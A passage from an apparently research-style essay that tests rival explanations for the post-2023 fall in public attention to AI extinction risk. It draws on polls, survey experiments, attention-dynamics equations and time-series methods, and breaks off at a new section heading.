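People sometimes point to AI's modest place in a ranking of worries as proof that other issues have pushed it aside. Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters about a range of issues between 20 and 23 March 2026, and these shares were extremely or very concerned:

| Issue | Extremely or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Inflation | 86% |
| Healthcare | 81% |
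| Gas prices | 80% |
| Political divisions | 80% |
| Unemployment | 73% |
| Attacks by Islamic terrorists | 73% |
| Attacks by other terrorists | 70% |
| Ability to pay bills | 70% |
| Gun violence | 69% |
| **Artificial intelligence** | **66%** |
| Iran getting a nuclear bomb | 66% |
| Antisemitism | 63% |
| Detentions by ICE, the immigration agency | 62% |

Nine issues ranked ahead of AI, but concern about AI had risen from 56 percent when Fox first asked in 2023 to 63 percent in December 2025 and 66 percent the following March. Each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the 10-point gain since 2023 is too large to be chance. Evidence of displacement would require a decline between at least two dates. A rank on one date doesn't show whether AI fell to tenth place, rose to it or had always been there.

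The table also suggests that any pool of worry is very large. The percentages add up to 939, so the average voter was extremely or very concerned about nine of the thirteen issues. Perhaps many people say "very concerned" to almost anything a pollster mentions. Even so, many voters were evidently concerned about AI while 86 percent were concerned about inflation. The Fox question doesn't mention extinction, and because there is no result from 2024, it can't show whether concern dipped in between.

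### Displacement within AI

The competing story could also be about AI. A newspaper with one AI reporter may run a piece on data centers in a week when it would otherwise have covered a warning about loss of control. A count of all articles about AI would not show this change.

Most of the debate about displacement has been about the opposite possibility, that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes. In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* argued that people should stop discussing a future doomsday when AI posed risks in the present, and researchers who study algorithmic bias made similar complaints.

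*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the complaint with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, recruited 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, recruited 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, all about AI's existential risks, all about its immediate risks, such as bias and misinformation, or all about its benefits. A control group read none. Participants in the first experiment then rated what AI was capable of causing. Those in the second rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how great their impact would be, and those in the third gave all three ratings.

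The existential headlines worked, in that they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, they should have lowered the ratings of immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
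| Capability | February 2024 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability | June 2024 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May 2024 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May 2024 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people care less about bias or job losses. Six of the seven estimates are positive, and the one negative estimate, which came close to significance in May, did not reappear in June's larger sample. The p-value is the probability of an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines made no difference, adjusted for the number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

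These experiments leave displacement within AI largely untested, for two reasons. First, they test whether news about existential risk lowers concern about immediate harms, but for displacement to explain the fall in concern about extinction, news about jobs or data centers would have to lower concern about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi did have one group read only about immediate risks and then rate existential ones, so their archived data could be used to test this. Second, displacement happens when an editor chooses one story over another, or a reader clicks on one and not the other, and an experiment that gives everyone the same five headlines removes that choice. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), makes the related point that the results weigh against distraction in individuals but leave open whether talk of existential risk diverts funding, expertise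 and regulators' attention.

An analysis from late 2023 used Google searches since January 2022 to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 topics, people and organizations connected with present harms, after allowing for interest in AI generally. Interest decreased for two and increased for two, while the effect on the other ten could not be distinguished from zero. The largest decrease was for copyright, at 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of interest in existential risk. Interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, increased by the same amount. The Ford Foundation also increased its funding for the League, from $570,000 over five years in 2021 to $1.33 million over three years in August 2023.

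The search estimates depend on the assumption that general interest in AI was the only shared cause of both sets of searches, which is unlikely. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises a similar difficulty for the claim that talk of existential risk increased hype and investment in AI, since the release of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear. A common cause like this makes two subjects rise together even if they compete, so it can hide displacement as well as create a false link.

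Existing surveys offer only indirect evidence on whether worry about jobs displaced worry about extinction, and most of it suggests otherwise. If displacement had occurred, worry about jobs should have grown as worry about extinction shrank. But workers' worry about their own jobs stayed flat from 2023 to 2025, and when pessimism about the wider job market increased after that, concern about extinction was rising too.

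Attention may have behaved differently from concern, as it did in the pandemic. No published count separates articles about AI catastrophe from articles about jobs, data centers and chatbots, so the closest evidence is the search data that Trippenbach and colleagues reported. The chatbot stories of August 2025 set off a surge in searches for "AI regulation", but they could have displaced very little attention from "AI extinction", because searches for that term were very rare throughout.

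## Where the three explanations predict different things

The timing of the fall in concern about extinction during 2024 fits all three explanations, because it happened during the fight over SB 1047, after warnings had become familiar, and during a war and a presidential election. Shocks may also simply have become rarer. No famous AI event occurred between late November 2023 and January 2025, so there may have been little to renew people's attention. This possibility is the baseline for comparing the three explanations.

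The explanations differ more in what else should have happened:

| | Cost realization | Fatigue | Displacement | Baseline: fewer shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the fall begins | When the costs of a remedy become prominent | After several similar warnings | When a rival issue arrives | When shocks become rarer |
| What a new shock does after the fall | Raises attention, but not policy support among people who expect to pay | Raises attention less than an equal shock did before, unless a long quiet period came first | Does little while the rival dominates, and as much as before once it fades | Raises attention as much as before |
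| Who loses interest first | People who expect to pay the most | People who followed the warnings most closely | People whom the rival issue affects most | No particular group |
| What happens when a rival issue fades | Nothing, unless the rival had made the costs prominent | Nothing | Attention recovers without a new shock | Nothing |
| What falls most | Policy support | Attention | Attention and salience | Attention |

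In the bottom row, attention falls most in three of the four columns, so the row can only separate cost realization from the other three. It does even that imperfectly, since people who play down a problem because they dislike the remedy will report less concern as well as less support.

### How much decline the baseline explains

Attention to almost anything falls after its peak. *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions* (Denrell and Kovács, 2015) tracked 662,868 words that first appeared in *The New York Times* between 1990 and 2006. Among words with at least ten mentions in their best year, 67 percent later dropped to zero. Some of these declines are due to chance. In simulated series with a constant average rate, 47 percent of those that reached ten mentions later fell below a tenth of their peak. Chance matters much less for a subject with thousands of articles a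 year, but anyone who picks a topic because it was once popular will still find a decline.

Choosing topics because they were once popular also distorts the comparison between explanations. Denrell and Kovács found that such samples make competition look weaker than it is, so a study of AI risk and other famous cases could underestimate displacement.

Attention can fade at different speeds even after similar events. Page views on related subjects had returned to about their earlier level three weeks after the attacks in Brussels in 2016 and at London Bridge in 2017, according to *Terrorist attacks sharpen the binary perception of "Us" vs. "Them"*. After the Paris attacks of 2015, they fell more slowly and then suddenly rose again about three weeks later.

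### What a new shock reveals

Laboratory research on habituation suggests how the response to new shocks should weaken under fatigue. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues, 2019) lists the regularities that researchers agree on. The response to a repeated stimulus often shrinks exponentially, and it shrinks faster when the repetitions are closer together. After several rounds of repetition and rest, it shrinks faster than it did at first.

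That last regularity implies a prediction that defenders of the fatigue explanation can't easily adjust afterwards. If the public tired of AI warnings in 2023 and recovered, a second wave of similar warnings should lose people's attention sooner than the first did. But news readers may not behave like laboratory subjects, and a warning with new content is not really the same stimulus.

Under cost realization, a shock can raise attention while lowering policy support. Johnston, Knott and Mendolia (2022), in *Climate Change Salience, Economic Insecurity, and Support for Mitigation Policies*, found something like this in Britain. They estimate that the heat wave of summer 2013 added about 191 newspaper articles on climate change in August, 47 percent of the monthly average. They also compared people in the same region and month who had experienced different numbers of hot days in the week before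 their interview. In 2012 and 2013, when unemployment was high, each day at least 6°C above normal lowered support for climate action by 0.02 points on a five-point scale. The decline was mainly among people who worked in carbon-intensive industries or felt financially insecure. In 2018 and 2019, when unemployment was low, hot weather had no such effect.

The effect is small, since even a full week of such heat would lower support by only 0.14 points. The timing is also a slight problem, because much of the heat came in July, when the number of articles hardly changed. Still, neither fatigue nor the baseline predicts that support would fall after a shock, least of all among the people with the most to lose.

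### One equation for all four

A single equation can represent the three explanations and the baseline:

A_t = rA_(t−1) + h_tS_t − kC_t − mR_t

A_t is attention in week t, and r is the fraction of last week's attention that remains. S_t is the size of the week's new shocks, and h_t is how much attention a shock of size 1 attracts. C_t is cost salience, R_t is the prominence of rival issues, and k and m are how much attention each unit of C_t and R_t removes, respectively. In the baseline, h stays constant, k and m are zero, and S is zero more often than it used to be. Fatigue reduces h after each shock, by about 26 percent in the example below. The earlier model of fatigue cut the response by 30 percent after each warning, and both figures are arbitrary.

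Suppose r is 0.8 and a shock adds 100 to attention. The increase falls to 80 after one week, 64 after two and about 51 after three, so nearly half of it disappears without any fatigue, cost or rival. Real attention often fades faster. For page views to lose nine tenths of their rise in three weeks, r would have to be about 0.46.

With fatigue, three equal shocks add 100, 74 and 55 to attention. The peaks on a chart may not show this decline, because each peak also includes the attention left over from earlier shocks. If the shocks come ten weeks apart, the peaks are 100, 85 and 64, and the fatigue is obvious. If they come four weeks apart, the peaks are 100, 115 and 102, and someone comparing their heights would wrongly conclude that there was no fatigue.

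The equation also shows why the shape of a decline is such weak evidence of its cause. Suppose that ordinary AI news adds 20 points a week. Attention settles at 100, where it gains and loses 20 points every week. If it then gains 4 points fewer each week, it falls to 90 in three weeks and eventually levels off at 80. A cost term of 4, a rival term of 4, a drop in the news from 20 to 16, or fatigue that had cut the response to the same news by a fifth would all produce this same curve. A researcher therefore needs separate measurements of shocks, costs and rivals before trying to estimate the equation.

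Later changes in attention are more informative. If a rival issue caused the decline and then disappears, attention rises from 80 back to 90 in three weeks without any new AI event. If fatigue caused the decline, a new shock of a size that once added 100 adds only 80.

In this equation a rival takes the same amount of attention whether or not there is a new warning. That is too simple, because a war probably also leaves editors with less room for the warning, which would reduce h as fatigue does. An influential model of online attention avoids this problem by letting boredom and competition slow a topic's growth. It comes from Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*:

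dL_i/dt = r_pL_i(1 − (r_c/K)Y_i − c∑L_j)

L_i is the amount of content about topic i, and the left side is its rate of change. Y_i is the amount of recent content on the same topic, with older content counting for less, so this term represents boredom. The sum covers all other topics, and c is the strength of competition between topics. The rates at which people produce and consume content are r_p and r_c, and K sets an upper limit on growth. The model has no cost term, which is reasonable for hashtags and films because they don't require anyone to make a sacrifice.

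Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues built the model to explain why attention was moving faster. Hashtags stayed among Twitter's 50 most used for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. They attribute the change to people producing and consuming more content. A similar trend would make attention to AI risk fade faster after each new warning even if nobody had tired of the subject, so a decline in r over the years is not evidence of fatigue.

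*Maximally chaotic competition for attention in the cultural domain* (Rusu, Gros and Sándor, 2026) simplifies this model to a single balance between boredom and competition. When boredom dominates, all topics settle at the same level of attention. When competition dominates, one topic takes all the attention. In between, if attention responds much faster than boredom builds up, topics can rise and fall irregularly forever without outside events. The settings that best match data on books, tweets and scientific papers lie in this middle region, so some declines may have no cause that can be dated. But the model treats all topics as identical, and catastrophic risk probably competes for attention somewhat differently from a hashtag.

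### Recessions

A recession competes with AI risk for attention because people worry about their jobs, and it also makes the cost of any remedy more prominent. Displacement and cost realization therefore both predict that attention to AI risk will fall when a recession starts and recover when it ends.

The American environmental movement met this problem around 1980. Sports Illustrated's *Whither the Earth?* (1980) reported that environmental groups were finding it harder to raise money and that reporters were finding it harder to get their stories onto front pages. The country had high inflation, an energy crisis and the start of a recession. Opponents accused environmentalists of raising the cost of living and destroying jobs. Some costs really were rising. An executive at the chemical company Union Carbide said the next 5 percent of the cleanup would cost as much as the first 95 percent.

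The baseline of fewer shocks fits this case badly, because the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the discovery of toxic waste at Love Canal were both recent. Polls showed that support for environmental goals had weakened "only slightly, if at all", even though attention had fallen, which fits displacement better than cost realization. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise and Fall of Ecological Economics* gives costs a larger role, describing a public in the early 1980s that was more worried about unemployment and feared that environmental rules would slow the economy. This retrospective essay gives no polling figures, so it is weaker evidence than the polls, but the recession had also deepened by the time it describes.

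Knowing whose views change doesn't necessarily distinguish cost realization from displacement. Meyer (2022), in *Do economic conditions affect climate change beliefs and support for climate action?*, estimates that a one-point rise in local unemployment made Americans in the labor force 3 to 5 points less likely to believe that climate change is real and requires action. The views of retired people and students tended not to change, according to *Do opinions regarding climate change adjust to economic conditions?* (2021), a summary of the research. Either explanation could account for this difference, because workers have the most to lose from expensive rules and also the most reason to be preoccupied with a recession.

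Coal layoffs come closer to separating cost realization from displacement, because miners who lose their jobs have more reason to worry about money but less reason to fear climate policy. In *Facing the Hard Truth*, Campa and Szucs (2026) studied 84 American counties that had more than 300 coal jobs in 2012, 48 of which had lost at least half of those jobs by 2020. Between 2012 and 2022, belief in climate change rose by about 10 points more in the counties with mass layoffs than in the others. Manufacturing layoffs had no clear effect. If money worries had displaced concern about the climate, belief should have fallen after both kinds of layoff.

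This is good evidence that an economic stake can keep belief low, but only weak evidence against displacement. Most coal jobs disappeared between 2012 and 2016, so a temporary distraction would have worn off long before the 2022 survey. Campa and Szucs think the miners' communities were protecting their self-image more than their income, since it is unpleasant to believe that your work harms the world. Both answers they counted as belief also called for action, so part of the change may have been in support for policy rather than in belief.

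The pandemic also caused a recession. Beiser-McGrath (2022), in *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern*, compared the same British people's answers in November 2019 and June 2020. The share naming climate change or the environment as the most important issue fell by about one percentage point. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 gives the environment full priority over economic growth, the average answer fell by about a quarter of a point. Over a similar period, Evensen and colleagues found little change in how serious people thought climate change was. Displacement predicts this combination of lower salience and steady concern.

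The details fit cost realization better. People who kept their jobs or found work after being unemployed gave the environment lower priority. Those who stayed unemployed gave it higher priority, although they presumably had at least as many money worries. Beiser-McGrath compares this to loss aversion, the tendency to care more about keeping something than about gaining it. However, the unemployed group was probably small, and the question mentioned reduced economic growth, so it measured willingness to accept a cost as much as interest in the subject.

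Asking about two remedies, one expensive and one nearly free, would better separate the causes during a recession. If people object to the cost, support should fall mainly for the expensive remedy. If the recession has only distracted them, there is no reason for support to fall more for one than for the other.

### Causes that act in sequence or together

More than one explanation may be right about the same decline. In Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues' model, boredom first slows a topic's growth, and newer topics then take the attention it has lost. A rival issue can therefore grow as an older one declines without having displaced it, and Downs's fourth stage can be read this way.

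Displacement could also come first. A war might crowd out reminders of AI risk for a year, and people who had become less worried might then be less willing than before to accept a cost. Their support would fall when a bill appeared, which would look like cost realization even though the war had caused most of the decline.

Causes can also weaken one another. People who hear fewer warnings because of an election tire of them more slowly, so displacement can postpone fatigue. The decline then can't be divided into fixed shares for each cause, because removing one would change the effect of the other.

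Some events should enter the equation as both a shock and a cost, because anyone who enters them as only one will misjudge the other effect. The fight over SB 1047 made costs prominent, but it also generated months of news about AI risk, so its first effect on attention may have been positive. DeepSeek's release in January 2025 was a major AI story and also gave people a new reason to fear that slowing down would help China.

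When political leaders dismiss a risk, concern falls among their supporters at a particular time, which can look like cost realization. E&E News' *Skepticism soared during the last recession. Will it again?* describes a dispute over whether cues from leaders or the economy drove climate skepticism. Growing familiarity with chatbots could look like fatigue, because concern would fall gradually, perhaps most among people who use AI every day.

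### The most useful observations

Four observations would do the most to separate the explanations:

1. The response to a later warning that is about as important as an earlier one, at a time when no rival issue dominates the news. A clearly smaller response would favour fatigue, and an equal one would favour the baseline.
2. The course of attention in the weeks after a rival issue fades, provided that nothing new happens in AI. Only displacement predicts a recovery, unless the rival had also made the costs of a remedy prominent.
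3. The difference between support for expensive remedies and support for cheap ones. If it widens as costs become prominent, cost realization is the likely reason, even if concern has not changed.
4. The people who changed most. Cost realization points to those who expect to pay, and fatigue to those who had followed the warnings most closely. Investors in AI companies may well belong to both groups, so the best comparison is between people who had heard equally many warnings but had different amounts to lose.

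## Testing the explanations with time series

Weekly data could show whether later AI warnings drew less attention than comparable earlier ones, and whether attention recovered when a rival issue faded. No known study has estimated the combined equation for AI risk. Estimating it would require weekly data on attention, shocks, cost salience and rival news, and researchers have built a similar series for each of these for other purposes.

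### Counting articles about AI risk

The usual method is to search a newspaper archive for articles that contain words from two lists. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) searched 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 for those with both an AI term and a risk term. The AI list had 33 entries. It left out "LLM", which is also a law degree, and matched "AI" only in capitals to avoid the surname Ai. The risk list had 139 word forms, including "danger", "fear" and "crisis". The search found 7,787 articles. Such articles made up 0.31 percent of the newspaper's output in 2016 and 7.70 percent in 2025.

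This seems to count against the assumption that attention peaked in 2023, but some of the rise could come from the method. Business articles often use words like "risk" and "crisis", so as more articles mention AI for any reason, more will match by accident. Shen used a statistical model to sort the articles into 18 topics and read 20 articles from each. In four topics, at most three of the 20 were about harm from AI. Shen dropped those topics but kept any with at least five relevant articles out of 20, so many accidental matches may remain. A stricter rule would require the mention of AI and the word like "risk" to appear in the same sentence.

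Accidental matches were even more common in Sweden. For *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched the opinion pages of Swedish newspapers from January 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 pieces containing "AI" or "artificial intelligence". They read them all and kept 74, because the rest mentioned AI only in passing. Three native speakers sorted the 74 by their main argument. Thirty-one were about short-term risks such as biased facial recognition, 11 were about long-term risks such as extinction, and 32 weren't about risk. The number of pieces jumped from January 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, and those on short-term risk increased the most. Academics wrote eight of the 11 pieces on long-term risk, and politicians wrote none.

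Reading every article gives much cleaner categories than a keyword search, but the Swedish data can't be used to test any explanation of a decline, because they end in October 2023 and the study's chart shows cumulative totals, which never go down. The numbers are also tiny. One mathematician wrote or co-wrote four of the 11 long-term pieces, so if that person had stopped writing, it would have looked like a national loss of interest.

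Missing articles can distort a count as well. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected AI news from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They began with 921,057 links and kept the 178,172 that came from a list of established news sites. They could download only 31,252 of those articles, because the rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls and sign-up pages. If older articles are more likely to have disappeared, a collection like this will show growth that never happened, so an archive that stores the full text is safer.

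Whatever the method, someone has to check the results by hand. *Narratives to Numbers* (2025) defines the two standard measures. *Precision* is the share of selected articles that a human reader would also select, and *recall* is the share of relevant articles that the method finds. For a time series, keeping both measures stable matters more than making them high. A search that finds 80 percent of the relevant articles in 2023 and 50 percent in 2025 will show a decline of more than a third even if coverage was constant. The researcher should therefore check a sample from every year.

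### Shocks, costs and rival news

Researchers must complete the list of shocks before they look at the coverage. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) is a good model. It takes its events from a database whose criteria don't depend on news coverage. The database counts an event as a disaster if it kills at least 10 people, affects at least 100, or leads to a state of emergency or a call for international help.

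A similar rule for AI might count as a shock every open letter signed by the head of a leading laboratory, every flagship model from a fixed list of companies, and every death that a court attributes to an AI system. The size of a shock also has to be measured by something other than coverage, such as the number of prominent signatories. The AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, would be a poor source of shocks because many of its entries come from newspapers. It would miss events that nobody reported, which are the ones that show a weak response.

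The closest model for measuring cost salience is an index of economic policy uncertainty. Landowska, Kłopotek and Zhang (2026), in *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland*, counted an article if it contained at least one word about the economy, one about policy and one about uncertainty. A cost salience index for AI could require an AI term, a remedy such as "regulation" or "pause", and a drawback such as "slow innovation" or "fall behind China".

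The number of matching articles depends heavily on the choice of words. As Landowska and colleagues revised their list, the share of nearly two million articles that matched fell from 8.9 to 1.2 percent. Human readers still confirmed only 70.2 percent of the matches in a sample. The six newspapers also entered the index in different years, and adding a newspaper that writes more about policy than the others would have caused an artificial jump. Landowska and colleagues removed such jumps by comparing the index with and without the new newspaper over the months when both versions existed, then rescaling the earlier part to match.

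Eisensee and Strömberg measured rival news by how many minutes evening newscasts gave to their first three segments. They called this *news pressure*. On 3 October 1995, when a jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder, those segments took up an average of 16.5 minutes of a half-hour program. A study of AI should leave AI stories out of the measure, since otherwise a very big AI story would count as its own rival.

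### Lagged regression

With these series, a researcher can estimate the combined equation by regression, which finds the values that bring predicted attention closest to actual attention. The regression is *lagged* because last week's attention is one of the predictors. It needs a constant, a, and an error term, e_t, for everything the equation leaves out. To test for fatigue, it also has to let the response to a shock shrink:

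A_t = a + rA_(t−1) + (h₀ − fE_t)S_t − kC_t − mR_t + e_t

E_t is again the number of earlier warnings that still affect people, h₀ is the response when there are none, and f is how much each earlier warning reduces that response. A clearly positive f supports fatigue, a positive k supports cost realization, and a positive m supports displacement. If all three are close to zero, the baseline explanation of fewer shocks is enough to account for the decline in attention.

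The regression can show that attention was lower when costs were prominent, after allowing for shocks and rivals, but not that costs were the reason. For example, chatbot use grew steadily in 2023 and 2024. If familiarity made people less interested in the dangers, the regression would attribute that effect to any included series that also grew steadily.

The data also contain less information than the number of weeks suggests. ChatGPT appeared about 200 weeks ago, but a week of high attention usually follows another. If attention and cost salience each keep 80 percent of their level from one week to the next, 200 weeks contain only about as much information on the correlation between them as 44 independent weeks would.

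### Vector autoregression and Granger tests

A *vector autoregression* gives every series its own equation. One equation predicts this week's attention from past attention, costs and rival issues, another predicts this week's costs from the same three series, and so on. A researcher can then trace how a sudden jump in one series changes the others over the following weeks. This suits AI risk because attention and the cost debate may affect each other.

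A *Granger test* is narrower. It checks whether adding past costs improves a forecast of attention based on attention's own past. If the forecast improves by more than chance would explain, costs "Granger-cause" attention. The term is misleading because one thing can help forecast another without causing it, as Christmas card sales do with Christmas. *Granger causal inference for climate change attribution* (2024) notes that researchers often call this "predictive causality" instead.

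Economists first thought these tests had established that money leads income, but the result weakened when they added more variables, according to an account quoted in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026). Leaving out a third variable can create a finding or hide one. Many economists turned instead to studying how income responds to unexpected changes in money. For AI, that would mean studying how attention responds to unexpected news about costs.

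In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) studied American attention to AI from 2017 to 2019, mainly to find out whether the public influenced Congress. The data were 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. Schiff used word lists to identify mentions of innovation, ethics and international competition, counted them by week, and analyzed the counts with vector autoregression and a related regression method.

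Congressional attention to AI seemed to follow public attention more than the reverse. When public tweeting rose by one standard deviation, congressional tweeting about AI in the same week was higher by 22 percent of its average. The link for innovation was similar, at 20 percent, but those for ethics and competition were not statistically significant. A rise in congressional tweeting went with only 2 percent more public tweeting. The vector autoregression gave a similar result, with past public tweets accounting for 9 to 10 percent of the variation in congressional ones. Other groups accounted for only 1 to 2 percent of the variation in public and newspaper attention.

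The order of events is less certain than this suggests. When Schiff used models with delays of one, two or three weeks and no same-week influence, the effects shrank and were no longer statistically significant. Most of the link was therefore within a single week, where weekly data can't show which group moved first. A hearing or a product launch could have influenced both groups, and Schiff acknowledges that the models included no such events.

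*Granger Causality in Extremes* (2024) illustrates the timing problem. If X affects Y after one second, and Y affects X one second after that, data recorded every two seconds can show strong effects in both directions at the same moment. Daily counts would help with AI news, but Schiff needed weekly counts because members of Congress tweeted about AI so rarely.

Schiff's word lists also probably work less well for newspaper articles than for tweets. They agreed well with hand-coding of 2,000 tweets, but Schiff didn't run that check on the articles. The innovation list, which included "potential" and "rise", matched 90 percent of the *Times* articles. A cost index made from common words would have the same problem, because a long article is likely to contain at least one of them whatever its subject.

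### When attention causes the cost debate

Legislators rarely write bills on subjects nobody is discussing. The warnings of 2023 probably helped produce SB 1047, which led to articles about what the bill would cost. So attention raises cost salience, even if cost salience then lowers attention.

Suppose that each cost article really does remove half an AI-risk article, so k is 0.5. But each additional AI-risk article also prompts g = 0.2 cost articles in the same week. Other events move the two counts independently, with standard deviations of 10 AI-risk articles and 2 cost articles. A regression of attention on costs will then estimate the effect of one cost article as

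(g × 10² − k × 2²) ÷ (g² × 10² + 2²) = (20 − 2) ÷ (4 + 4) = +2.25

The true effect is −0.5, but the regression reports that cost articles increase attention. Reverse causation has hidden cost realization completely.

Using last week's costs instead of this week's reduces that problem but can create the opposite error. SB 1047 appeared nearly a year after the open letter of March 2023, and its costs were most prominent six months later, when attention might already have been fading. In the equation, attention falls by the same fraction every week. If it actually fades in some other way, the estimated effect of the cost debate can include part of an ordinary decline.

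One remedy is to look for cost news whose timing didn't depend on attention that week. California's legislature had to finish its session by 31 August 2024, and the governor had until 30 September to sign or veto its bills. Once SB 1047 had reached this stage, its costs were bound to be in the news in those weeks. A researcher could compare attention just before and after such deadlines.

That comparison has another problem, because an article about the cost of SB 1047 is also an article about AI risk. Suppose a newspaper group publishes 40 AI-risk articles a week. It then adds 10 articles about the bill's costs, while its other AI-risk articles drop to 35. The total rises to 45, although interest in the risk itself may have fallen. Leaving out the cost articles doesn't solve this, since the reporters who covered the bill might otherwise have written the missing five. It would be better to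 measure coverage of costs in newspapers and attention somewhere else, such as in searches for AI risk.

### False displacement in share measures

If a newspaper publishes 50 AI articles among 1,000 in a normal week, AI has a 5 percent share. If a war breaks out and the newspaper adds 500 articles about it, AI's share falls by a third, to 3.3 percent, even though the newspaper still publishes 50 AI articles.

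Shares also produce negative correlations by arithmetic. Suppose that k topics, where k is now just a number of topics, have shares that always add up to 100 percent. Suppose too that they are interchangeable, meaning that every share has the same variance, σ², and every pair has the same correlation, ρ. Since the total never changes, its variance is zero:

kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ² = 0, so ρ = −1 ÷ (k − 1)

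With two topics the correlation is −1, with five it is −0.25, and with 20 it is about −0.05. Researchers who sort all news into five broad subjects should therefore expect some apparent displacement even if the topics don't compete. Real topics aren't interchangeable, so individual correlations will differ, but the average still tends to be negative.

Raw counts avoid this problem as long as the set of outlets stays fixed. Spisak and colleagues rightly checked that the number of climate links on Facebook had fallen along with their share. The problem mostly disappears for a television newscast because the program's length is fixed, so a smaller share means fewer minutes.

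Google Trends reports only a term's share of searches, and it rescales every download to a peak of 100, so downloads for different periods use different units. If the same week in 2023 scores 100 in one download and 40 in another, multiplying the first series by 0.4 puts both on the same scale so they can be joined. Google also uses a sample of searches, which adds considerable noise for rare terms such as "AI extinction".

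Google (2025) announced a newer service that removes the rescaling problem, a programming interface with consistently scaled data for the past 1,800 days, including weekly totals. The numbers would still be shares of all searches, and Google was opening access only to a limited group of testers. In December 2026 the period reaches back to about the start of 2022, early enough to include the release of ChatGPT. By early 2028 it will no longer include the open letter of March 2023, so researchers should save the data before then.

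### Disasters and the Olympics

The strongest remedy for these problems is to find big news events unrelated to the issue under study. In May 1999, a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people on the same day as a school shooting near Atlanta. American network news didn't cover the storm, and its victims got no American relief. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, a similar storm made the evening news, and the American ambassador declared it a disaster two days later.

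Eisensee and Strömberg tested whether this holds generally, using 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The networks covered roughly a tenth of them, and the American government's disaster office sent relief to 19 percent. Severe disasters attract both reporters and relief, so comparing covered disasters with the rest would prove little. The Olympic Games fill the news without affecting how severe foreign disasters are, so a drop in coverage during the Games must come from the competition for space.

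A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to be on the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. It had to kill three times as many people to have the same chance of relief as a disaster on ordinary days. News pressure had a similar effect. When the first three news segments took 2.4 minutes longer on average over the 40 days after a disaster, the disaster was 4 points less likely to be covered and 3 points less likely to receive relief.

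Three checks supported the results. News pressure was unrelated to how many people a disaster killed or affected, after controlling for season, country and type of disaster. Leaving out the four most political summer Games did not change the effect on relief. Excluding days with disaster stories from the calculation of news pressure barely changed its effect.

Eisensee and Strömberg also used the unrelated events to estimate how coverage affects policy. Covered disasters were 29 percentage points more likely to receive relief, but only 13 to 16 points more likely after adjusting for deaths and people affected. For disasters that got on the news only because little else was happening, they estimated that coverage raised the chance of relief by 68 points, though this figure is very uncertain, with a standard error of 25 points. A similar design could test whether AI coverage affects concern,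 if polls were frequent enough.

They also looked for "disaster fatigue", which would make networks less likely to cover a disaster soon after a similar one. Instead, a disaster was about 7 percent more likely to make the news if the networks had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. But three days is a very short time, so the result is weak evidence about whether a tenth warning would get less attention after two years.

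### Comparable events for AI

Several large events since late 2022 had dates that owed nothing to AI:

- **20 November–18 December 2022:** the men's football World Cup, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- **6 May 2023:** the coronation of King Charles III, five days after the news of Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google.
- **26 July–11 August 2024:** the Paris Olympics, shortly before the final votes on SB 1047.
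- **26 September 2024:** Hurricane Helene's landfall in Florida, three days before the veto of SB 1047.
- **21 April–8 May 2025:** the death of Pope Francis and the election of Leo XIV.
- **6–22 February 2026:** the Winter Olympics in Italy.
- **11 June–19 July 2026:** the men's football World Cup in North America.

The test would compare AI shocks that fell in these periods with similar shocks that didn't. If displacement is real, the first group should have received less coverage. Each competing event must still be checked for hidden links to AI. The papal election is less suitable than it looks because two days later Leo XIV mentioned AI when explaining his choice of name, which made the new pope part of the AI news.

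AI companies can also schedule model releases to avoid big events such as the Olympics, whereas nobody schedules earthquakes. If companies save their most important releases for quiet weeks, the releases that coincide with big events will be less newsworthy to begin with. Accidents, leaks and court rulings are better for this test because companies have less control over their timing.

A positive result would show that rival news can reduce attention to AI risk, but not that it caused the decline after 2023. To estimate how much of the decline it explains, the researcher would have to multiply the estimated effect by the actual increase in rival news and compare the result with the size of the decline.

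### Comparing countries

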